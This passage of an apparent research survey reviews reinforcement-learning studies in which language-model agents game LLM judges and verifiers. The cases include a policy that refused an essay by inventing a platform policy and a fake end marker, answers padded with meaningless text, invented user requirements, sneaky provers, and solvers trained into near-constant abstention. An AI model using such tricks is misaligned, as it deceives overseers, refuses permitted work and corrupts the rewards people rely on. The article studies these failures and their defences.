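
In the last row, agent A lowered the team's score, but the product of the two negative numbers is positive, so training reinforces what A wrote. If the code follows the description, this rule does not consistently push agents towards higher scores from the judge. That could explain why the judge's average score for the counterfactual team fell on held-out problems between steps 120 and 240, while the team's pass rate stayed at 0.60. With little pressure to raise its score, the team would also be less likely to learn to game the judge.

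This can't be the full explanation, because the team's pass rate on the training problems rose by 0.13, almost as much as under shared reward. Park didn't test the teams on held-out problems before training, so it's unclear how much of the 0.60 was already there. I would want to see the standard form of counterfactual credit tested before recommending it as a defence.

### What the judge rewarded in failing code

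In one case the judge gave 0.8 to code that failed every test, writing that the team had "demonstrated a clear understanding of the mathematical concepts" and had improved its work through peer review. It gave 0.9 to a malformed one-line solution to a problem about nested parentheses. Because the judge reads the conversation as well as the code, a team can earn credit for looking diligent. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists a related failure, communication padding, in which agents write longer messages because a judge scores them.

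Across 1,000 held-out attempts, failing code received an average score of 0.61 and passing code 0.73. With 0.5 as the threshold for acceptance, the judge accepted failing code in 40.5 per cent of all attempts and rejected passing code in only 1.3 per cent. About half of the attempts passed, so the judge accepted roughly four in five failing programs, and its MCC was about 0.26. Uniformly generous scores would do no harm under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. But passing code scored only 0.12 higher on average, so any habit of presentation that raised the score by more than that could outweigh correctness.

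Park also looked for simpler explanations of the gap:

- To look for free-riding, Park replaced one trained agent with the untrained model. The judge's score for the teams changed by no more than 0.03. Park reads this as little free-riding, but replacing an idle agent would also change very little.
- To look for sandbagging, or deliberately holding back, Park compared what agents contributed alone and in a team. No credit rule produced a clear pattern.
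- A simple classifier that used only word frequencies could tell attempts with a large gap from those with a small one 67 to 74 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Park calls this a collusion probe. The highest figure came from the single agent, which had nobody to collude with, so the classifier was probably picking up wording or the type of problem.

An early sign that agents behaved differently when told that they were monitored disappeared with more seeds and longer training.

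This student report covers one pair of models and one kind of task. It uses 50 test problems, so a single problem shifts a run's pass rate by two percentage points. The report provides good evidence that a weak judge can reward a team highly for code that fails. Its evidence that the credit rule changes how much the team exploits this weakness is promising but needs replication.

### Judges that reason before scoring

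A better judge is an obvious remedy, and Liu and colleagues tested it with single policies instead of teams. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight reasoning model. It graded about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these grades to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then learned to match its scores through reinforcement learning. After training, each judge stayed fixed while it supplied the reward for policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The gold judge then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

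Agreement in the next table is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with a marking guide for each request | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
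| Reasoning, 8B, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but usually below the longest-reasoning judge |
| Reasoning, 8B, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Policies hacked every non-reasoning judge. Larger ones raised the peak in the policies' gold scores and delayed the later decline, but did not prevent it. A reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters resisted hacking better than its non-reasoning counterpart, though gold scores still declined eventually.

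The judges in the second and last rows agreed with the gold judge about equally often on ordinary answers, but produced opposite results when used in training. Training moves a policy towards answers that its judge overrates, and a fixed test set may contain no such answers.

The outputs show that the apparent success in the last row is misleading. The policies' gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. One Llama policy had learned a single strategy, which appeared consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, citing a platform policy against writing essays. It then wrote a false marker for the end of its response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had requested. The gold judge treated the invented policy as real and gave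 high marks. The judge's instructions already included a warning about answers designed to win a high score, and further changes to the instructions didn't help.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, but 39.1 per cent on harder technical requests. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the technical requests. Its answers added requirements that the user had not made, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine and mark down the competing answer for missing them.

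The reasoning judges may have inherited the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to deceive the smaller model could deceive the larger one too. This would fit the results for reasoning judges that never saw the gold judge's reasoning, where policies learned exploits that didn't work on the gold judge. It doesn't fully explain the success against GPT-4.1, which suggests that many models share some weaknesses. A stronger model that reviews the judge's decisions may therefore not give a team an independent check.

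### Paying agents to persuade one another

A fixed judge can also reward agents for their effect on each other. *MAPoRL* (Chanwoo Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models together to discuss a question over several turns, with a majority vote deciding the final answer. The verifier that scored them had finished training beforehand, on sampled solutions labelled by whether the final answer was correct. It classified about 91 per cent of solutions correctly on school mathematics and 92 per cent on questions about whether one statement follows from another.

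In the main version of the reward, an agent's reward for a turn is the average of its own score and the mean score of all the agents in later turns. Suppose two agents each take two turns. If the first agent's first answer scores 0.2 and the agents' second answers score 0.9 and 0.7, the first agent's reward for its first answer is (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5. A poor answer can therefore earn a good reward if it leads to better ones.

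The researchers added four optional bonuses:

| What happens between one turn and the next | Bonus |
|---|---|
| An agent corrects its answer when the majority was already right | α₁ |
| An agent corrects its answer when the majority was wrong | α₀ |
| The majority becomes right after the agent gave a right answer | β₁ |
| The majority becomes right after the agent gave a wrong answer | β₀ |

The opposite changes carry equal penalties. For example, an agent loses β₀ if it gives a wrong answer and the majority then changes from right to wrong.

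Rewarding persuasion alone would encourage gaming, since a confident falsehood could get as large a reward as a good argument. Here the bonus depends on the group ending up with the right answer, which removes much of that incentive. The β₀ bonus is riskier because an agent can only get it by being wrong first. With β₀ = 2 and β₁ = 0, an agent could score higher by opening with a mistake that the others will correct than by giving the right answer.

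The measurements show no sign of this. With β₀ at 2, the majority moved from wrong to right after an agent's wrong answer in 1.6 per cent of cases, down from 2.3 per cent without the bonus. Park and colleagues report that this bonus improved collaboration, while the bonus for persuading others with a right answer slightly worsened it. The second result is uncertain because the table's column labels don't match the definitions in its caption. Recalculating by those definitions turns the small decline into an improvement of about a tenth of a percentage point.

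The agents did game the verifier in other ways. At first they gave very short answers with little reasoning. When the researchers penalised answers under 50 tokens, some agents used alternative end markers or, on the language questions, padded their answers with meaningless text. Others repeated tokens or added stray text after the final answer. The researchers addressed these tricks one at a time with penalties and an extra prompt that checked for proper reasoning.

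Despite this, the discussions led to more correct answers. After training on the language questions, three agents reached 72.0 per cent on the mathematics problems by the third turn, compared with 64.0 per cent for untrained agents. Training on mathematics raised accuracy on the language questions from 46.8 to 50.7 per cent. Accuracy was measured against the true answers, so these gains can't come only from getting higher scores from the verifier. However, the agents could see the verifier's score for every earlier answer, and they may have partly learned to follow those scores, which helps when the verifier is right but would also spread its errors.

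### What changes when the judge can learn

When the judge is fixed, researchers can sometimes predict before training which of its flaws a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. Some of these judges accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. For each trick, the researchers multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it, and called the result exposure.

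Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per training step. A trick that appears in 3 per cent of them and gets past the judge 60 per cent of the time earns about 4.6 rewards per step. A trick that appears in 1 per cent and works 90 per cent of the time earns about 2.3. The first should take over sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second. In the main experiment, a policy exploited a trick in 12 runs. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the trick with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six.

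Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When few answers in a group are correct, a trick that the judge accepts scores well above the group average, and GRPO gives it an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. A team working on tasks near the limit of its ability may therefore be especially prone to learning to trick the judge.

The method has limits. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and almost never produced the tricks on its own, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its earlier training data. Exposure also predicts only the first trick. In several runs, a trick that the judge accepted more often later replaced it.

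In two further runs, the researchers blocked the trick that had originally won out. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, and the policy then turned to a different trick. MAPoRL added a length penalty, and its agents also found another weakness. Both changes resemble a single update to a judge.

If a judge learned throughout training, its acceptance rates would change as the agents changed, so an exposure score measured at the start would soon be out of date. Liu and colleagues recommend developing judges this way, using adversarial answers, but they did not test it. Experiments with fixed judges can't show whether repeated updates would remove a judge's flaws faster than agents find them, or introduce new ones. The answer probably depends on whether the judge learns from correct labels or from its own verdicts.

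## Experiments in which generator and verifier learn together from known answers

When tasks have known answers, developers can use them instead of relying on a fixed judge. They can reward the whole team for reaching the right final answer, or keep training the verifier on the generator's current outputs, labeled as correct or incorrect. Both methods limit gaming, but the agents can still learn behaviors that earn reward without solving the task, some of which involve no deception.

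### Rewarding a draft for what the team makes of it

In December 2024, Motwani and colleagues trained a generator, a critic (which the paper calls a verifier) and a refiner, all starting as copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

For each training question, the generator wrote three drafts. The critic wrote three critiques of each draft, and the refiner wrote three final answers in response to each critique, for 27 final answers in total. A program scored each final answer 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. A critique's value was the average score of the three final answers that followed it, and a draft's value was the average of its three critiques' values. Drafts and critiques with values above 0.5 counted as good, and the rest counted as bad.

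Suppose a draft gives the wrong answer and receives these three critiques:

| Critique of the wrong draft | Correct final answers | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the mistake and explains it | 3 of 3 | 1 | Good |
| Says vaguely that the second step looks wrong | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | Good |
| Praises the draft | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | Bad |

The draft's value is (1 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 2/3. Its answer is wrong, but it counts as good because the refiner usually corrects it, and the generator then learns to imitate it. A correct draft would count as bad if the other agents made five of its nine final answers wrong.

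The critic gets a low value for praising a wrong draft, because the refiner then tends to keep the mistake. The reward is based on ground truth and reaches each agent through its teammates, so pleasing a teammate brings no reward in itself. The experiment is therefore a better test of role drift, in which an agent neglects its own job because another makes up for it. For example, the generator could become careless, or the critic could solve the problem itself instead of commenting on the draft.

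The trained generator's drafts were correct 53.5 per cent of the time on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, compared with 52.5 per cent for the untrained model under the same voting procedure, so the generator did not become careless. The critic did some of the solving, which helps the team but makes the critic partly a second generator. Accuracy was 55.75 per cent after the critique, as graded by GPT-4, which assessed each stage, and the published examples of trained critiques end with the critic's own answer.

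After the labelling, all three agents learned to imitate their good outputs. The critic and refiner also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred output more likely relative to a rejected one. The generator did not, because DPO lowered its accuracy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH.

| | One run | Majority vote of three runs |
|---|---|---|
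| Untrained model alone | 49.50 | 52.50 |
| Untrained team | 51.75 | 53.50 |
| Trained team | 52.25 | 57.25 |

The paper's main reported gain is from 49.5 to 57.25, but part of it comes from voting. In a single run, the trained team beat the untrained team by only half a point, well within the variation between test samples.

The labels are also noisy. A critique that leads to a correct answer one time in three still has a 26 per cent chance of being labelled good, which requires at least two correct answers out of three. Motwani and colleagues give a mathematical argument that their labels lead to improvement, but its error bound is loose for a tree this small. With three branches and 7,500 questions, the 95 per cent bound allows a draft's estimated value to be wrong by up to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

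All the training data came from the untrained copies, in a single round. The agents never learned from one another's trained behaviour, so they had no opportunity to discover how to exploit it.

*ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Ton and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence about flattery. In it, a generator, called the actor, and a critic exchange messages for five rounds. A message's reward is the estimated chance that the discussion will end with the right answer. The researchers estimated this by simulating one more round several times and counting the correct answers.

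The researchers created training examples by asking an agent to argue for a target answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and comparing the result with what the agent wrote unaided. If arguing for the right answer raised the team's chance of success by more than a set amount, the agent learned to prefer that message to its own. If arguing for a wrong answer lowered the chance by as much, the agent learned to prefer its own message. The critic trained first, and the generator then trained to make the best use of it.

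Untrained critics were "too agreeable" and often failed to challenge a wrong answer. Trained critics disagreed more and gave more detailed reasons. Motwani and colleagues show a similar change with a problem about sharing 12 cans of soda among a boy's siblings. The draft answer overlooked two of the brothers. An untrained critic repeated the mistake and added "Well done!", while a trained critic counted all six siblings and corrected the answer. In both teams, critics were flattering before the agents trained together, and training on known answers seems to have reduced the flattery.

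However, this evidence comes from reading examples, since neither paper reports how often critics approved wrong answers. The preferred critiques in ACC-Collab also came partly from a critic that already knew the answer. A critic that imitates them could learn to sound certain as well as to find mistakes.

The new disagreements seem to have been mostly useful, since accuracy rose with training. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, an untrained team based on Llama-3-8B scored about 81 per cent. Training only the critic raised this to 83.4 per cent, training only the generator to 86.7 per cent, and training both to 88.7 per cent.

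Gemma-2 teams, however, fell from about 58 to 51 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. A second round of training raised the Mistral team's score on a set of reasoning tasks from 51.9 to 60.1 per cent but lowered the Gemma team's from 51.3 to 47.5. Because more training doesn't always help, even with rewards based on known answers, Estornell and colleagues use held-out questions to decide whether to continue.

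### Updating the judge while the policy learns

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between a static judge and an updated one. The researchers trained small policies on 10,000 mathematics problems. The judge was a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters that estimated whether the policy's solution was correct, given the question and the reference answer. In one condition the judge's weights stayed fixed, and in another the researchers updated them at every training step. A third condition replaced the learned judge with Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference.

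Math-Verify wrongly rejects solutions more often than it wrongly accepts them. On a test set, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct solutions, often because the answer was in an unexpected format. The researchers therefore used it on the policy's current outputs only to pick out a correct solution. Another language model rewrote that solution to reach a wrong answer, and Math-Verify checked that the new answer was wrong. The reward model then learned to score the original above the rewrite.

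The next table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, in per cent, recalculated from the individual scores because two of the published averages don't match them. The larger discrepancy is for the static judge with Qwen, where the published average is 38.9.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B policy | Llama-3.2-1B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Math-Verify | 57.5 | 42.2 |
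| Static reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Updated reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |

With the static judge, the policy's reward jumped to nearly 1 after about 120 steps while its accuracy on test problems collapsed, which is clear evidence of gaming. With the updated judge, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

The two judges scored almost the same on a fixed benchmark, so their scores would not have predicted this difference. The reward model classified 89.4 per cent of solutions correctly before the policy began training, and about 89.7 per cent throughout the run in which it was updated. Liu and colleagues found the same problem with fixed judges.

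It is less obvious why the updates worked, because the reward model was never trained on the policy's tricks labelled as wrong. Its wrong examples were altered copies of correct solutions. One plausible explanation is that each copy kept the policy's current style. If the policy had picked up a phrase that the reward model scored too highly, both the correct solution and its altered copy would contain the phrase, so the reward model would learn to ignore it. Hong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

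The method is also probably weak on hard problems. If none of the policy's attempts at a problem is correct, there is nothing to copy, and the judge gets no update from that problem. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments with fixed judges, policies learned to exploit tricks specifically on hard problems.

Math-Verify alone did almost as well as the updated judge. The experiment is therefore good evidence that updating the judge with known answers can prevent a collapse, but it gives little reason to use a learned judge where a simple program can check the answer.

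*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) trained a model to look for the verifier's weaknesses, whereas the policies in the runs above found the judge's weaknesses by chance. The training used school mathematics problems with known answers. A helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that a smaller verifier rated as convincing, and a sneaky prover earned reward for wrong ones that it rated as convincing. Kirchner and colleagues repeatedly retrained the verifier on the provers' solutions, each accurately labeled as right or wrong. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate.

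They also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As the models trained, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Retraining had made the verifier more robust, but the people had no such training, so a generator that can no longer fool its own verifier may still fool others.

Later work has mostly left out the sneaky prover. In *RL Tango* (2025), for example, the verifier learns from the generator's ordinary mistakes. DeepSeekMath-V2 extends trained verifiers to proofs without reference answers. Experiments without a deliberate deceiver provide weaker evidence of how well a verifier would withstand one.

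### Rewards for individual steps

Checking only the final answer gives a generator one piece of feedback on a long solution, so *RL Tango* adds a verifier that judges every step. The generator is a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the verifier is a general model of the same size that starts out worse at mathematics. Training alternates between three generator updates and one verifier update.

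The generator receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. For a solution with K steps, it also gains 1/K for each step the verifier marks correct and loses 1/K for each step marked incorrect. The verifier receives 1 if its overall verdict matches the truth, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. Its reward does not measure whether its verdicts on individual steps are right.

After 200 generator updates, the average score on five competition-mathematics benchmarks was 46.1 per cent, compared with 37.0 per cent for GRPO with the final-answer reward alone. The score on AIME 2025 rose from 10 to 20 per cent, but that is a difference of only three problems out of 30.

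The generator could game the step verdicts by writing steps that are easy to approve, such as restating the question. The final-answer reward limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive, because two solutions with the same final answer can earn different step scores. The researchers tried to reduce the risk by starting the step scores' weight at only 0.1 and lowering it to 0.001 during training.

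The paper also argues that its verifier is harder to exploit because it samples its verdicts, so the same step may get different verdicts. Sampling is a weak defence, because a verifier that usually overrates a certain kind of step will still overrate it on average.

The main experiments did not directly test whether the generator gamed the step scores. The closest they came was a toy task in which smaller models joined the last letters of a list of words, so a program could check which steps were correct. The verifier's step verdicts became more accurate when both agents learned. When the verifier was frozen, its poor verdicts held the generator back for about 20 updates, and the generator ended up performing worse than one trained without a verifier.

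Joint training improved the verifier in these experiments, but an accurate verifier can still have a flaw that the generator is learning to exploit. A direct test would compare the step scores with the true share of correct steps throughout training, especially in solutions with wrong final answers.

There is also a way to raise the step reward without fooling the verifier. Dividing by K is supposed to prevent any preference for longer or shorter solutions. But the published formula then normalises the rewards of all the steps in the group together and adds up the results for each solution. Suppose a group has two solutions, and the verifier approves every step in both:

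| Solution | Reward per step | Normalised reward per step | Total for the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 long steps | 0.5 | +2.24 | +4.47 |
| 10 short steps | 0.1 | −0.45 | −4.47 |

Both solutions received a total of 1 before normalisation, but training now favours the one with fewer steps. The generator could therefore gain by putting the same reasoning into fewer, longer steps, which may also be harder to check. If the verifier rejected every step, training would instead favour the solution with more steps. The effect would matter most when all the final answers in a group are correct, because the final-answer reward then gives no solution an advantage.

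### Collapses that suit both agents

Rewarding a verifier for matching known answers gives it an incentive to stop being fooled by the generator. Other failures are more stable because neither agent can easily earn more reward by changing its behavior.

Early in the development of *RL Tango*, the generator got most problems wrong, and the verifier soon learned to answer "incorrect" every time. If 90 per cent of solutions are wrong, always answering "incorrect" earns the reward for a right verdict 90 per cent of the time. The habit is also hard to unlearn under GRPO, which compares several verdicts on the same solution. If all of them are "incorrect", they are all right or all wrong, so none gains an advantage from its correctness. Meanwhile, the generator gets step scores that carry little information.

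The researchers fixed the collapse by giving more weight to verdicts on the rarer kind of solution, correct or wrong. Each verdict's weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions of that kind in the batch. In a batch with 90 wrong solutions and 10 correct ones, a verdict on a correct solution counts three times as much as a verdict on a wrong one. This reduces the total weight of the wrong solutions from nine times that of the correct ones to three times. The reweighting has to start early, while the verifier still answers "correct" often enough for training to reinforce that answer.

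*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two more collapses in a system where one model is both generator and verifier. The model writes programs, and tests determine which are correct. As verifier, it then reads two of its programs together and scores each one. The scores are scaled to run from 0 to 1, where 1 means correct. A score within 0.2 of the true value earns one minus its distance from that value, and any other score earns nothing. The verifier's reward is the average for the two programs. If it gives a correct program 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, its reward is 0.9. If it gives the correct program 0.7 and the wrong one still 0.1, the first score earns nothing and the reward falls to 0.45.

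The 0.2 limit prevents what the researchers call the safe bet collapse, in which the verifier gives every program a middling score. Without the limit, a score of 0.5 always receives a reward of 0.5. A verifier that can tell at all which answer is likelier could get a higher average reward by committing to that answer, so the collapse probably affects verifiers that are little better than guessing.

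In the "empty solution loop", the generator writes empty or obviously wrong programs, which the verifier easily recognises, earning nearly full reward. Because both roles share the same weights, a model could keep earning the verifier's reward while getting worse at programming. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues train the verifier only on pairs in which at least one program is correct, so a model that stops writing correct programs also stops earning the verifier's reward.

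It isn't entirely clear how the loop starts. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the reward for a verdict changes the probability of that verdict, not of the program under review. Any effect on the programs would have to come through the shared weights. Once every program in a group fails, GRPO gives none of them an advantage, so their rewards don't move the generator back toward programs that pass. Singh and colleagues don't include measurements of either collapse in their main results, so it is hard to say how quickly the collapses develop or how common they are.

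Under this rule, every training pair includes at least one correct program, so the verifier may also learn to expect one. On hard problems, though, both programs are often wrong.

With these rules in place, the model trained for both roles solved between 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points more problems at the first attempt than a model trained only to write programs, with the same number of training samples for each. Verifiers trained on the generator's current programs also chose better solutions than verifiers trained on programs collected beforehand, which supports retraining the verifier as the generator changes.

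Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tried a version that should be especially prone to the empty solution loop. They rewarded models only for judging their own answers to mathematics problems, so a model received no direct penalty for writing bad answers. They removed malformed answers and questions on which every answer was wrong, then trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers.

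The models did not collapse. The smallest reached an average accuracy of 21.7 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 20.2 per cent after ordinary training on solving problems. The largest reached 38.4 per cent, compared with 38.9 per cent, and used about a quarter as many tokens. Training can therefore avoid the loop even without rewarding correct solutions, though the filters may be the reason.

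Training models to solve problems did not reliably make them better judges of solutions. When Chen and colleagues asked models to judge another model's solutions, ordinary training raised the largest model's accuracy from 64.5 to 68.8 per cent but lowered the mid-sized model's from 59.8 to 55.2 per cent. A generator can therefore improve faster than the verifier that checks it, unless the verifier gets its own training.

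The usual signs of gaming do not always reveal these collapses. In the invented cases below, an accepted solution again earns 1 and a rejected solution earns 0.

| Case | Correct solutions | Verifier's accuracy | Over-reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator games the verifier | 50% | 66% | +0.30 |
| Verifier always answers "incorrect" | 10% | 90% | −0.10 |
| Generator writes only empty programs | 0% | 100% | 0 |

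The verifier looks best when the team is useless, so developers need to track how many problems the generator really solves and test the verifier on a balanced set of correct and wrong solutions. Fresh labelled examples can correct a verifier that the generator has fooled, but they would not help here, because the verifier's verdicts are already right. These collapses required changes to the reward or to the choice of training examples.

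### Teaching a solver when to abstain

Agarwal and colleagues tested rewards that change during training because their solver–auditor model predicts that the two agents will not settle down under fixed rewards. Their solver, based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, reads a programming problem and either writes a program or abstains. The auditor then either writes one test that it predicts the program will fail or lets the program pass. Separate tests show whether the program is correct.

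The researchers first decided how much they valued each outcome:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct program that the auditor passes | 1.0 |
| Wrong program that the auditor catches | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program that the auditor flags | −0.3 |
| Wrong program that the auditor misses | −1.0 |

These values are not the training rewards, which an automatic controller chose from eight prepared sets. In each of 80 rounds, the agents trained under one set, and the controller measured the average value of their behaviour on held-out problems. It usually picked sets that had worked well recently but sometimes tried others.

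The main measure was the hallucination rate, the share of all responses that were wrong programs. With the adaptive rewards, it fell from 0.619 to 0.286. It ended at 0.608 with a fixed reward based on whether each agent was right or wrong, and at 0.598 with a second set of fixed rewards. A solver trained alone for the same number of updates ended at 0.622, so adding an auditor under fixed rewards made almost no difference.

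The solver abstained more often, which can lower its hallucination rate by itself. The programs it did write were also correct more often, so it was abstaining selectively. The auditor's contribution to the improvement is less clear, because it caught fewer wrong programs than before.

In a separate run, the researchers trained a solver alone and rewarded it for abstaining. It ended up abstaining almost every time. The values in the table illustrate how this can happen. If they were the rewards and there was no auditor, a solver with probability p of being correct would expect 2p − 1 from an attempt and 0.1 from abstaining, so it should attempt a problem only if p is above 0.55. If an auditor caught every mistake and never flagged a correct program, the solver would expect 0.5 + 0.5p from an attempt. That is always more than it would get by abstaining, so a good auditor can give a solver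 a reason to keep trying.

Each condition had only one training run. The published confidence intervals reflect differences between test problems, not between runs, so another random seed could give a noticeably different result. The experiment also provides little evidence about deception, because training used separate tests that caught every wrong program, whether or not the auditor noticed it.

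The benefits carried over only partly to LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems. The solver trained with adaptive rewards wrote wrong programs for 56.75 per cent of the problems, compared with 84 per cent for the solver trained with the fixed right-or-wrong reward. But it also solved fewer problems. The fixed-reward solver solved at most 16 per cent, so the adaptive one must have abstained or run out of space on more than 27 per cent. By the researchers' own values, adapted for this benchmark, the adaptive solver did worse than the untrained model. It had learned how cautious to be from a different set of problems, and that made it too cautious on these.

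## Training on a learned verdict where no answer key exists

A program that compares final answers with a reference can't tell whether a proof written in ordinary language is valid. To train a generator to write proofs, developers need a verifier that can judge proofs nobody has marked before. The verifier must learn from either a limited stock of expert judgements or the models' own output. The more its training relies on the models' output, the more easily it can learn to accept the generator's mistakes.

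### Checking the checker in DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that both writes and grades proofs, which DeepSeek released in November 2025. To train it, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scored 0.

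The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score s′. If the mathematicians gave the proof a score of s, the verifier's reward is

R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

and R_format is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 if it doesn't.

This reward depends on the score but not on the list of faults. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the mathematicians gave it a score of 0. A verifier that misses this error, objects to a correct step and also gives a score of 0 receives the full reward. Anyone who used its comments to repair the proof would be fixing the wrong step.

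Shao and colleagues therefore asked mathematicians to grade a set of the verifier's analyses, according to whether the faults were real and justified the score. They trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, on these grades and multiplied its score into the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The verifier now loses its reward for inventing a fault, provided that the second checker recognises the fault as invented. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. But the second checker produced both quality figures, and training had rewarded the verifier for raising its quality rating. The same rise would appear if the verifier had learned to invent faults that the second checker accepts as real. New grades from mathematicians could have shown whether the analyses had actually improved.

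The concern is realistic. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a critic trained partly on how well its critiques matched human ones. When the measure counted only how many of the human points the critic covered, the critic wrote too many critiques. Stricter measures, including a learned checker, worked for a while, but late in training the critic began repeating identical critiques. Its critique reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Multiplying the rewards, as Shao and colleagues did, partly protects against this, because a highly rated analysis earns nothing if its score is completely wrong.

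The generator writes a proof followed by an assessment of it, including its own score s′. The researchers added the assessment because a generator asked to write and grade a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. If s is now the verifier's score for the proof, the generator's reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 s + 0.24 R_Z), where R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

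and R_meta is the grade for the quality of the self-assessment. The next table gives the reward in five invented cases, assuming that the format is right and R_meta is 1.

| Proof and self-assessment | Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof, called correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed proof, flaw admitted | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed proof, called correct | 0 | 1 | 0 |
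| Flawed proof that fools the verifier, called correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed proof that fools the verifier, flaw admitted | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

As long as the verifier is right, honesty pays. But the formula measures honesty by agreement with the verifier, so a generator that reports a flaw the verifier has missed loses 0.24. The system therefore depends on a verifier that keeps up with the generator, which requires labels for new and harder proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

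1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. The second checker reviews each analysis that reports a fault several times, and a majority of the reviews decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label. If no reported fault survives review, the label is 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to mathematicians.

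Labels from repeated analyses can teach the verifier to find in one attempt flaws that previously took many. If each analysis has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw, a single analysis misses it nine times in ten, but 64 analyses all miss it only about once in 850. If the chance is zero, however, the procedure labels the flawed proof as correct no matter how many analyses it runs, and training teaches the verifier to approve similar proofs. The generator and verifier may well miss the same flaws, because each round's generator starts from the verifier's weights, and later verifiers start from a model that combines both abilities.

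The system relies on three sets of judgements by mathematicians: scores for proofs, grades for the verifier's analyses, and labels for new proofs in the earlier rounds. In the last two rounds, the automatic procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement when checked, but give no figures.

The finished model did very well in competitions, with mathematicians grading its proofs:

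| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US and Canadian undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors on the other | 98.3% |

The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. These results rule out the kind of failure Hong and colleagues saw with a static reward model, where accuracy collapsed as the reward approached its maximum. A generator that had mostly learned to fool its verifier would not write proofs that mathematicians accept.

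The competition results don't rule out gaming on a smaller scale. The three competitions contain 24 problems, and each submitted proof came from a search that started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The paper's tests on 91 in-house problems and on the Olympiad shortlist can't measure how often the verifier accepts a flawed proof during ordinary training, because they used the system's own verifier as the grader. There was also no comparison run with a frozen verifier or without the second checker, so the success can't be credited to updating the verifier or to adding the second checker.

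### Why a judge accepts the answer in front of it

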